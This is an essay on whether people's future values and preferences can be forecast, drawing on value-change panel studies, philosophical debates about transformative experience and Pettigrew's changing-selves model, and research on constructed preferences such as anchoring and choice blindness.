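| Born | Score in 2000 | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 0.4 (age 50) | 0.8 (age 70) |
| 1970 | 0 (age 30) | 0.4 (age 50) |
| 1990 | – | 0 (age 30) |

Two explanations fit the table equally well. The more obvious one is that security rises by 0.2 with every decade of age. The other is that ageing has no effect, but each generation starts out 0.4 lower than the one born twenty years earlier, and events between 2000 and 2020, such as terrorist attacks and a financial crisis, raised everybody's score by 0.4. Surveying more people would not show which is right, because both explanations predict the same scores.

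Explanations based on ageing and on history can lead to different forecasts. If ageing is the cause, people born in 1970 will score 0.8 when they reach 70 in 2040, but if history is the cause and the next twenty years are calm, they will stay at 0.4. To choose between the forecasts, a researcher has to make an assumption that doesn't come from the scores, for instance that history had no effect.

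The German panels are especially vulnerable to this problem because nearly all their members were born within about twelve years of one another, which leaves few older or younger people to compare them with at any one time. Smallenbroek and colleagues themselves suggest that the economic crisis of 2007–08 may have limited openness among young adults.

Because of the same ambiguity, two teams drew opposite conclusions from the Dutch panel. Leijen and colleagues sorted its members into four generations and measured each person's age relative to their generation's average, so the large differences between old and young showed up as differences between generations. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used each person's age on joining the panel and ten narrower birth cohorts. New members joined throughout the study, so the researchers could compare, for example, two people born in 1970 who joined at 38 and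 44. Most of the differences then showed up as effects of age. The two teams found similar gaps between old and young on most values, but hedonism was the only value for which both attributed a gap to generation.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu compared people born in the same year, but someone who joined at 44 did so six years later than someone who joined at 38. The effects of the period could therefore be mistaken for effects of age. To limit this, they left out the pandemic year of 2020 and adjusted for unemployment and economic growth. Universalism was lower when unemployment was high, and achievement and benevolence were higher when the economy was growing. The adjustment works only if these two measures capture the historical influences that mattered, and terrorism or migration may also have affected values.

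The Dutch finding that change slows with age is more secure than the estimate of how much change ageing causes, because a historical event that raises everyone's score equally can't explain why people of 30 change faster than people of 60 over the same years. The finding would still be wrong if events in those years affected the young more than the old, as they might if the young are more impressionable.

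### How the pattern varies across Europe

Dobewall and colleagues looked for a common direction of value change with age in 26 countries, using European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2015. Each round of the survey samples new people, so they followed birth cohorts instead of individuals. For example, they compared Swedes born between 1965 and 1976 in an early round with different Swedes born in the same years in a later one. If the samples are representative, a change in a cohort's average can't be due to differences between generations, but it could still be an effect of history, which they did not try to estimate.

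The move from openness towards conservation was more widespread than the move from self-enhancement towards self-transcendence, and about twice as fast. Most cohorts in most countries became more conservative in Schwartz's sense. The main exceptions were middle-aged cohorts in much of northern and western Europe, and in Greece, Poland and Russia.

Self-transcendence rose almost everywhere between late adolescence and young adulthood. After that, its course depended on the region.

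| Region | Self-transcendence after young adulthood |
|---|---|
| Northern and western Europe | Rose until middle age in most countries |
| Southern Europe | Rose weakly, if at all |
| Eastern Europe | Hardly changed in most countries |

In much of eastern Europe, older people care more than younger people about others' welfare relative to their own success, but the cohorts had apparently differed from the start and had not changed in this direction as they aged. A forecaster who relied on the gap between old and young would predict a change that did not happen in those cohorts. In Germany, Finland, Cyprus and Sweden, younger cohorts cared more about others' welfare relative to their own success than older cohorts had at the same age, so a single survey there would understate how much people change.

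Self-transcendence rose faster with age in richer countries, but a country's wealth did not explain how fast conservation rose. In Ireland, which the economic crisis struck early and hard, self-transcendence fell among people born before 1954, contrary to the pattern in its region. This looks more like an effect of history than of age. Dobewall and colleagues nevertheless conclude that change with age is coherent across Europe and predictable in direction. Their results support this fairly well for conservation, but mainly among the young for self-transcendence.

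### Guessing a person's age from their values

If values changed strongly and uniformly with age, it should be possible to estimate a person's age roughly from their values. Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, tried to predict age from the answers of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. The participants, whose average age was 27.5, had taken an online quiz from *TIME* magazine that told them which Star Wars characters shared their values. The team fitted its models to 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest.

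The four broad value groups explained about 4% of the variance in age, the ten basic values about 10%, and the 20 separate questions about 12%. The more detailed measures explained more because questions about the same value could be related to age in opposite ways. Among the questions on conformity, wanting to show respect was associated with being older, while wanting to behave properly was associated with being younger. More complex machine-learning models did no better than ordinary regression.

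Gvirtz and colleagues also had the models predict which of two randomly chosen people was older. The models were right 55% to 61% of the time, depending on how much detail they had, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy reached 70% only when the two people were more than 20 years apart in age, and about 81% when the gap was 36 years or more.

Even a perfect score on this task would not show that anyone's values had changed. If each generation in a country formed its own values at 18 and kept them for life, a model could learn to guess ages there very accurately, but every forecast of change would be wrong. Gvirtz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out such cohort effects. If everyone's values instead changed drastically but in different directions, age would be impossible to guess.

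The result does limit how well age can predict values. If the best weighted combination of all 20 answers shares only 12% of its variance with age, then age can explain no more than 12% of the variation in any single answer, assuming a straight-line relationship. The 12% might be somewhat higher in a sample with more old people.

### What an age trend adds for one person

An average trend would be a good guide to Ada's future if everyone changed at about the same pace, but people in both German panels differed considerably in pace. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that some Dutch participants changed twice as fast as the average while others did not change at all. Thalmayer and colleagues found no significant differences in pace among Americans, but their study lasted only three years, which is probably too short to tell a slow personal trend from ordinary fluctuation in people's answers.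 When Pop and David (2026) pooled 35 studies of value change in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, they also found very large differences between the studies' results.

The German activists make a rough calculation possible. Suppose the average change is m, and individual changes scatter around it with a standard deviation of s. A forecast of no change has an expected squared error of m² + s², and a forecast that adds the average trend has one of s². The skill of the trend forecast against "no change" is therefore

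skill = m² ÷ (m² + s²)

Among the activists, individual rates of change had a standard deviation of about 0.17 points per four years on a nine-point scale. If people kept to their own rates, s would be about 0.75 points over the whole study. The table assumes the rates follow a bell curve. Its last column also allows for ordinary fluctuation in a person's first and last answers.

| Value group | Average change, in points | People moving against the trend | Skill in predicting true positions | Skill in predicting answers |
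|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.49 | 26% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.22 | 38% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.20 | 39% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Knowing the trend therefore helps somewhat in predicting conservation over nearly two decades. For the other two groups it removes very little error, and for openness, whose average ended where it began, it removes none. The trend helps even less with shorter forecasts. Four years ahead, the trend in conservation would reduce the error in predicting an activist's answer by only about 1%. These figures also overstate how well the method works, because they use the trend of the same people whose scores they predict. A forecaster who applied that trend to another generation or country might get the direction of change wrong.

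The Dutch results are similar. Age, gender, birth cohort, time in the panel and the state of the economy together explained from 0.4% (for self-direction) to 5.7% (for universalism) of the variance in scores. Stable differences between people explained 41% to 57%. What someone valued a few years ago should therefore nearly always predict their future values better than their age does.

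## The view that some new values cannot be foreseen

A person's past answers about their values predict their future values well only if nothing happens to give them values they have never had. Some philosophers think this does happen, and that the person cannot foresee it. For example, a woman who has never taken much interest in children may have a baby and find that she cares about the baby more than about her work, her friends or her own safety. On this view, she could not have known beforehand what that would be like, however well she knew herself.

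The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a version of the problem in the 1980s. *Big Decisions*, first published in 2006, compares decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or the largest scales of the universe. Decision theory likewise suits ordinary decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella, but not big ones that change the person who makes them. An earlier summary, Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, contrasts such decisions with converting and drifting. People who drift acquire new values in small steps, without facing a big decision. Love can work like this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but after decades together a couple may have preferences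 and plans they could not have imagined at the start.

### Paul's argument about having a first child

L. A. Paul gave the best-known argument for this view. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) considers people who decide whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like for them. Her argument has five steps.

1. To choose rationally, a person must judge, at least roughly, how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is.
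2. For these people, the most important outcomes concern what it would be like to be a parent or to remain childless.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one.
4. A childless person therefore cannot judge, even roughly, how good that outcome would be for them.
5. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to remain childless, on the basis of what they think having one would be like.

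Paul supports the third step with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. A personally transformative experience changes what it is like to be the person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative but rarely personally transformative. A transformative experience in the full sense is both, and Paul thinks having a first child is one for most people.

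According to the fourth step, prospective parents can't use even the rules that decision theorists have for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use this rule to choose the plain steak over the odd-sounding seafood, because she has eaten good and bad versions of both. But someone who has never tasted Vegemite, or anything like it, can't use the rule. She can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she doesn't know how intense either would be.

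Several philosophers deny the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman suggests that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling, and Amy Kind suggests that a person with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already know what becoming a parent is like, in which case it would not be transformative for them. This reply preserves the definition, but the argument then applies to fewer people, because some childless people could choose in the ordinary way. Similar experience is much less help to someone blind from birth who wonders what it would be like to see.

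### Imagining, predicting and choosing

If a person cannot imagine what they will come to value, they may also be unable to predict it or rationally choose it. Paul draws the conclusion about prediction. She argues that because Mary doesn't know what seeing red will be like, she cannot know which emotions, beliefs and desires it will cause. Similarly, a woman expecting her first child may wonder whether she will care less about her career or love her partner more. "Who knows?" Paul writes, because the answer depends on what having the child is like for her.

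But this does not follow. A doctor who has never taken heroin can predict that a patient who takes it every day will come to crave it. Paul allows in a footnote that Mary, with her complete knowledge of the science, might be able to work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause. Paul's point is that ordinary people don't have that knowledge. If so, they can't predict their new values because they lack evidence about causes, and other people can supply some of that evidence.

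Even people who can imagine a new value may be unable to predict that they will adopt it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then suddenly lost interest and committed herself to particle physics. She might once have been able to imagine vividly what loving physics would be like without having any reason to expect that she would come to love it.

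A person may be able to predict a value without knowing whether it would be rational to choose it. Suppose Ada, who now cares more about her career than about family life, learns from a perfectly reliable test that she would reverse that order if she had a child. She still has to decide whether to choose by her present values or by those she would acquire, and better evidence about her future would not settle this. The reverse question is whether someone can rationally choose an experience they cannot imagine.

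### What other people's experience can show

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can predict whether they would value an experience unlike any they have had. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, which offers an experience new to almost every visitor. Entry is free, and every one of thousands of customers has said that they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but this testimony is excellent evidence that she would value it too, so it would be rational for her to go in. Most people do not know what extreme torture is like either, but they can still tell that they should avoid it. When testimony is mixed, it can still guide predictions. If half of those who try durian fruit quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should think it 50% likely that she would enjoy it.

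They think Paul's fourth step confuses knowing what an experience is like with estimating how valuable it would be. They add that her argument would rule out far more than she intends. A first date might lead to parenthood, so if nobody can put a value on parenthood beforehand, decision theory could not help anyone decide whether to go on one.

Pettigrew shows how to turn testimony into a calculation. A prospective parent can treat her own future utility, meaning a number for how much she will value an outcome, as one more unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather. Suppose 10% of parents give being a parent a utility of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. If a woman knows nothing else that is relevant, she can apply the same percentages to herself:

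expected utility = (0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8

If remaining childless has a utility of 0, the calculation slightly favours it because, although 70% of parents are glad of their choice, the others regret theirs so strongly. She reached this result without imagining anything about parenthood.

Paul has two answers to this kind of reply. The first is that the evidence is poor. Many of the studies available to her in 2015 found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with life, on average, than people without children, but the results were mixed. She suspects that more research would help only up to a point, because a person would still need to know which group of parents they would join.

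The philosopher Sarah Moss raises a related worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline an epidural does not know that her own chance of calling it miraculous is 50%. Pettigrew agrees that she can't justifiably just copy the figure for one large group, but thinks she can include her uncertainty about smaller groups in her estimate. For example, if an anxious woman thinks it equally likely that 30% or 50% of anxious parents regret having children, she can put her own chance of regret at 40%. Such an estimate is reasonable but may still be far from certain.

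Paul's other answer is about authenticity. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because childless people do better on average. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should not count. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that people who choose like this no longer own their decisions and leave their future to "Big Data". She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new experience is like. Pettigrew objects that this question ignores everything else that matters about the outcome, such as its moral value or its effect on a person's long-term goals. He also denies that relying on statistics means deferring to other people's values, arguing that Sally would use other parents' reports as evidence about her own.

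The dispute about authenticity doesn't matter to a forecaster, because the statistics could predict Sally's reaction correctly even if it would be a mistake for her to live by them. Sally's difficulty is that parents describe having children after the change, using their new values. Paul notes that having a child may change a parent's preferences so that they like an outcome they would once have disliked. If other mothers say they are glad they had children, this is evidence that Sally would be glad too, but it doesn't settle whether she should become a person who would be glad.

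### Working towards a value one does not yet grasp

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks this way of describing the problem gives too large a role to a single decision. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, her book *Aspiration* (2018) rejects the assumption that a person simply decides to change and the transformation then takes its own course. People can work towards a new value, a process Callard calls aspiration. One of her examples, described in Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved*, is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music despite having had little interest in it.

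Callard calls the reasons that guide such a person proleptic. According to The Portobello Bookshop's description of the book, they are defective versions of the reasons the person expects to grasp later, and the person knows they are defective. A student might go to a concert because she suspects there is something in a symphony that she can't yet hear. Her choice is guided by a partial idea of what she is aiming at.

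If Callard is right, people can foresee some of their new values in outline, because they are trying to acquire them. A forecaster who knew that a student was working hard to appreciate music would have a reason to expect her to value it more in ten years, though the strength of that reason would depend on how many such students give up. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. Students without that desire seem especially likely to give up.

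### Pettigrew's proposal for choosing between one's selves

Pettigrew offers a way to choose when a person's values may change. He suggests treating a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The value of an option *a* is then

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values develop, and P(s | a) is the probability the present self gives s if they choose a. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is the utility self i gives the result, and αₛ,ᵢ is the weight self i receives, with the weights adding up to 1 for each s. The person takes a weighted average of their different selves' utilities in each possible future, then averages those results, weighting each by how likely they think that future is.

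Pettigrew argues that only the present self's probabilities count, because beliefs share a goal, the truth, and a rational person's present beliefs already reflect what they know about their past and future ones. Utilities don't share a goal, so a future self could fairly complain if the present self ignored its utilities.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. At present she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. She gives it a utility of 2 and conservation work a utility of 6. But she knows people often take on values that suit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and would then give police work a utility of 18. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same.

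Pettigrew treats the change as certain. The table adds the possibility that her values don't change. It gives her later self a weight of 0.4 and her past and present selves a combined weight of 0.6.

| Option and later self | Utility for her past and present selves | Utility for her later self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation, same values | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police, values conformity more | 2 | 18 | 8.4 |
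| Police, same values | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If Aneri thinks it 70% likely that police work would change her values, joining the police has a value of (0.7 × 8.4) + (0.3 × 2) = 6.48, so she should join. If she thinks it only 50% likely, the value is 5.2, and she should choose conservation. The two options have equal value at 62.5%. A good forecast of her values would therefore be useful to her, even if she could not imagine enjoying police work.

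The answer also depends on the weights. If the change is certain, Aneri should join the police whenever her later self has a weight above one quarter. With a weight of 0.2, police work scores 5.2 and she should choose conservation, whereas with 0.4 it scores 8.4. (The calculation also assumes that her different selves measure utility on the same scale, which some philosophers doubt is possible.)

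Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the rational part of the theory requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to 1. Pettigrew does suggest, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, giving more weight to selves who share more of one's present memories, beliefs and values. He also thinks that past selves may deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

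Burri tests this advice on two people planning their pensions. Fernando wants to irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to his present values supports the donation. Fernanda now prefers the portraits but knows that she will later prefer to give to charity, so the same advice supports the portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, so it can justify either choice. In a 2021 blog post for Open for Debate, which shares the book's title, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew concedes that a person's duties to their other selves leave "a lot of wiggle room".

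### What an outside forecaster needs

To predict what Aneri will value if she joins the police, a forecaster would need to know how police work has changed other recruits' values and how closely she resembles those recruits. The forecaster would not need to imagine being her, or to know her weights, which they would need only to predict whether she will join. If nearly all the recruits came to value conformity more, and by similar amounts, the forecast could be accurate even if none of them had been able to imagine the change. The forecast would be poor if some came to value conformity more and others less, for reasons that nobody could observe beforehand.

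In that case, as with age trends, a forecaster might still predict the average for a large group correctly but be badly wrong about Aneri. In Pettigrew's invented figures for parents, for example, the average utility is −0.8, but no parent gives that figure.

The forecaster also has to learn from people who resemble the person in question. Many parents wanted children, so their reports may be misleading about a woman who would have a child only reluctantly. Her own feelings would help show which parents she resembles, even if she is wrong about what parenthood will be like.

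The Templeton Foundation reports that Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach them. If they do, that would support Paul's claim about imagination. To test whether an outsider could have predicted the parents' new values, researchers would have to measure each parent's values before and after the birth and check whether different parents' values changed in similar ways.

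Some experiences have no previous cases to learn from. If surgeons gave someone an implant that provided an entirely new sense, there would be no earlier patients to describe how it had changed their values. A forecaster could study people who had gained sight or hearing, but would have to guess whether the new sense would affect the patient in the same way.

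## The view that there is often no fixed preference to forecast

Many psychologists think that, when making specific choices, people often have no ranking of the options until somebody asks, and that they then build one from whatever the wording, the alternatives and their recent experience bring to mind. For example, a man who has never thought about what a wireless keyboard is worth to him may work out a price only because a researcher asks for one. This view is a challenge to forecasts of what someone will want, because they seem to assume that the person wants, or will want, something definite.

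### Stable tastes and changing skills

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the opposite view, arguing that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, when someone's behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in income, prices, or less visible factors such as the time and effort an activity takes.

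Music looks like a counterexample, because people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is musical appreciation, which they produce for themselves:

M = M(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent on music, and S is the listener's skill, which grows with past listening. They call this skill "consumption capital". A practised listener needs less time to get the same appreciation, so she chooses more of it even though her desire for it has not changed.

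Suppose Ada needs an hour of listening to produce one unit of music appreciation at age 20, but only 20 minutes at age 40. If this change leads her to want four units a week instead of one, her weekly listening rises from 60 minutes to 80. If she wants only two units, it falls to 40. The theory fits both outcomes, and nobody can observe appreciation or skill directly to check which explanation is true. If two sisters go to the same concerts and only one comes to love them, a defender of the theory can suppose that only she gained much skill.

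Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly. They call it trivial, because it only amounts to applying economists' standard logic as widely as possible, and they ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. It does produce some predictions. For example, they treat heroin as the reverse of music, since past use makes euphoria harder to obtain, and they infer that a rise in price should reduce addicts' use of heroin much less than it reduces time spent on a beneficial habit. But they admit that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

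The thesis helps a forecaster less than it seems to. Even if Ada's underlying tastes never change, her choices will change with her skills, so to predict whether she will go to concerts at 60, a forecaster has to predict how much music she will hear before then.

### Answers that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between two bets can conflict with the prices they put on them. Offered a pair such as a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $80, many people choose the first bet but ask a higher price to sell the second. This pattern, called preference reversal, is hard to explain if people simply look up a stored preference. A common explanation is that thinking about a price draws attention to the size of the prize. A forecaster who had asked these people only for their prices would predict the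 wrong choice.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, reviews other effects of this kind. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the figures are equivalent. The wording and order of survey questions also affect the answers.

The political scientist Philip Converse suspected that some survey answers don't reflect any opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he noticed that on some political questions, Americans' answers four years apart were about as closely correlated as answers two years apart. Converse suggested that a minority of people held firm opinions while the rest answered more or less at random. The settled dispositions model, in which each person varies around their own baseline, also predicts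 this pattern.

A hypothetical yes-or-no question shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose that yes and no are equally common. Answers to any two surveys will correlate at 0.4 if 40% of people have firm opinions and 60% toss a coin, as Converse's explanation implies. They will correlate just as strongly if everybody leans one way and gives their usual answer about 82% of the time. A third survey would not help, because under both explanations 55% of people would give the same answer all three times. With a fourth survey, the shares would differ slightly, at 47.5% under Converse's explanation and 44.5% under the other. A forecaster who knew every person's leaning could predict 82% of answers if Converse were wrong, but only 70% if he were right, because the forecaster would be guessing for the 60% who toss a coin.

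John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers a less drastic account, in which most people hold a mixture of considerations, some of them conflicting, and answer survey questions from whichever are at the top of their minds. Ada might have seven thoughts in favour of a new road and three against. If each is equally likely to occur to her first, and she answers from that one, she will support the road 70% of the time. She has no fixed position on the road, though her thoughts about it are fairly stable.

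### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people know what ordinary products are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students wrote whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

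The digits were irrelevant but had a large effect on the prices students offered. The table shows the average offer for each fifth of the students, from the lowest digits to the highest.

| Digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
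| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

On average, every group valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one, as did more than 95% of individual students. But students with the highest digits offered more for the trackball than students with the lowest digits offered for the keyboard.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a student has only a rough range in mind, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine. If her digits set the price at $25, the range does not settle whether she should buy, and she may say yes for no good reason. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25. An economist who saw only her later answers might conclude that she had known her preferences all along.

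Familiarity with the product did not seem to remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people first listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they named their own price for hearing more of it, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes cannot even tell whether an experience they have sampled is good or bad.

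The effect of random numbers on prices now looks weaker than it did in 2003. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), pooled 53 studies. Where the number was openly random, its correlation with people's prices averaged 0.21, or about 4% of the variance, compared with 10% to 27% in the original experiment, depending on the product. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pooled 2,601 results on all kinds of judgement, found a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one for random numbers. People therefore seem to have a better idea of what things are worth to them than the first experiment suggested.

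### Defending opinions they had rejected

The prices people put on unfamiliar goods might be easy to influence while their moral opinions are firm. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people in a park in Sweden. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated statements on current issues, such as whether the state may monitor email on a large scale.

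The experimenters used a trick questionnaire that reversed some statements after participants had rated them. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenters asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, including two that had been reversed.

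Participants noticed only about 47% of the reversals, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. Even among answers at the ends of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed, and people who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than others. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness."

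Hall and colleagues conclude that moral attitudes are potentially very flexible. But the participants may have trusted the page in front of them over their own memory, and then explained what it seemed to show. The evidence conflicts on whether the trick changes anything beyond the conversation. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick before a Swedish election and shifted some people's voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried it before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and did not shift voting intentions.

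The Argentine team interviewed 56 people face to face, who detected 40% of the altered answers. The interviewers then told them that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed, but none of those who had favoured a candidate switched. In an online version that more than 3,000 people completed, participants corrected 45% of the altered answers, and 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a group with unaltered answers. That difference could easily be chance. Forecasts based on these people's stated voting intentions would have been mostly right, even though many of them had just defended opinions they did not hold.

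### How choosing changes what people like

People may also come to prefer something because they chose it. In the usual experiment, they rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The rating of the chosen item tends to go up and that of the rejected one down. The traditional explanation is that people feel uneasy about what they gave up and persuade themselves that they chose well.

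Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that part of the change is an illusion. Suppose Ada slightly prefers oranges to chocolate, but rates them equally at first because her ratings contain some error. She will probably choose the orange and rate it higher the second time, although her preference has not changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 studies that had dealt with this problem, with 2,191 participants in total, and still found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

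Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, measured how much of the change in people's ratings after a choice is caused by choosing. They had 123 people rate 108 snacks twice. Among those who chose between snacks after the first rating and before the second, the gap between chosen and rejected snacks widened by 5.0 points. Among those who rated the snacks twice before choosing, it widened by 2.6 points, which cannot be an effect of the choice. Choosing therefore accounted for only about half of the 5.0-point change.

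The change was largest when the two snacks had similar ratings and people were unsure of those ratings. Lee and Daunizeau think this is because a hard choice makes people consider the options more carefully. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly for taste. Forced to choose, she thinks about her health, and on this account she comes to prefer the orange before she chooses it. Health then counts for more in her later ratings.

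When an option is well defined and the choice is obvious, choosing seems to have no such effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) randomly paired a lottery with one that was clearly better or clearly worse, so chance determined whether people took or rejected it. Whether they had taken or rejected it made almost no difference to how often they later chose it over a third lottery.

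Even in Lee and Daunizeau's experiment, each person's ranking stayed mostly the same, with the two sets of ratings correlating at 0.86 on average. But the changes that do occur may last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations higher three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves. A nearly random choice could therefore create a lasting preference that nobody could have predicted from the earlier ratings.

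### Which forecasts the view threatens

According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers think preferences fall somewhere between fixed and improvised. They think people construct preferences mainly when a kind of choice is new to them. Kanwal and Tran stress how changeable preferences are, but still describe abstract values as relatively persistent.

The panel studies support them on this point. Identical wording in every survey might lead everyone to give similar answers each time, but it would not explain why members of the Dutch panel tended to rank in the same order relative to one another.

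Asking the same question repeatedly can also reveal a leaning that a single answer can miss. If Ada supports the new road 70% of the time, one answer has a 30% chance of misrepresenting her leaning. That chance falls to 16% for the majority of five independent answers and 5% for the majority of fifteen. But averaging can't reveal a leaning in one of Converse's coin-tossers, who has none, and it can't remove an influence that is the same in every survey, such as a loaded phrase.

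The view therefore casts most doubt on forecasts of specific choices in unfamiliar situations, especially between options the person finds about equally attractive. A forecaster might predict quite accurately how much Ada will value security at 60 but have little idea whether she will accept an unexpected job abroad. Her answer could depend on whether the employer first mentions the salary or the distance from her family. Knowing how the employer would present the offer might improve the prediction, just as knowing the students' digits would have helped someone predict their prices, though no one needed the digits to predict that they would rank the keyboard above the trackball.

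A preference that began arbitrarily can still be easy to forecast once it has formed. If Ada settles in a city because of a choice that could have gone either way, and comes to love city life, a forecaster can predict her future preference as well as if she had always had it. But her preference would be weaker evidence of what she would want on reflection, since a slightly different start might have left her equally attached to the countryside.

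## Whether changes in values fit together, and what life events do to them

A person's past answers about their values are the best guide to their future values, and knowing their age slightly improves predictions for some values. Links between changes might also help, because if people who come to value security more usually also come to value conformity more and stimulation less, there are fewer separate changes to predict. Knowing about life events might help too, if having a child or moving abroad changes most people's values in the same way.

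### Do neighbouring values change together?

Schwartz's value circle describes differences between people, and one person's values need not change in the same pattern. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gave a reason to expect that they do. Suppose a woman has come to care more about both conformity and self-direction, and her boss asks her to do something she objects to. Whether she complies or refuses, she will go against one of these values. After enough situations like this, she may resolve the tension by caring less about one of them.

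Researchers measured values twice in each of four samples: 811 school students in and around Germany (nine months apart), 129 British university students (a year apart), another 119 British students (three months apart) and 135 Australian adults (two years apart). They then plotted the changes, placing values that had risen and fallen together close to each other and values that had moved in opposite directions far apart.

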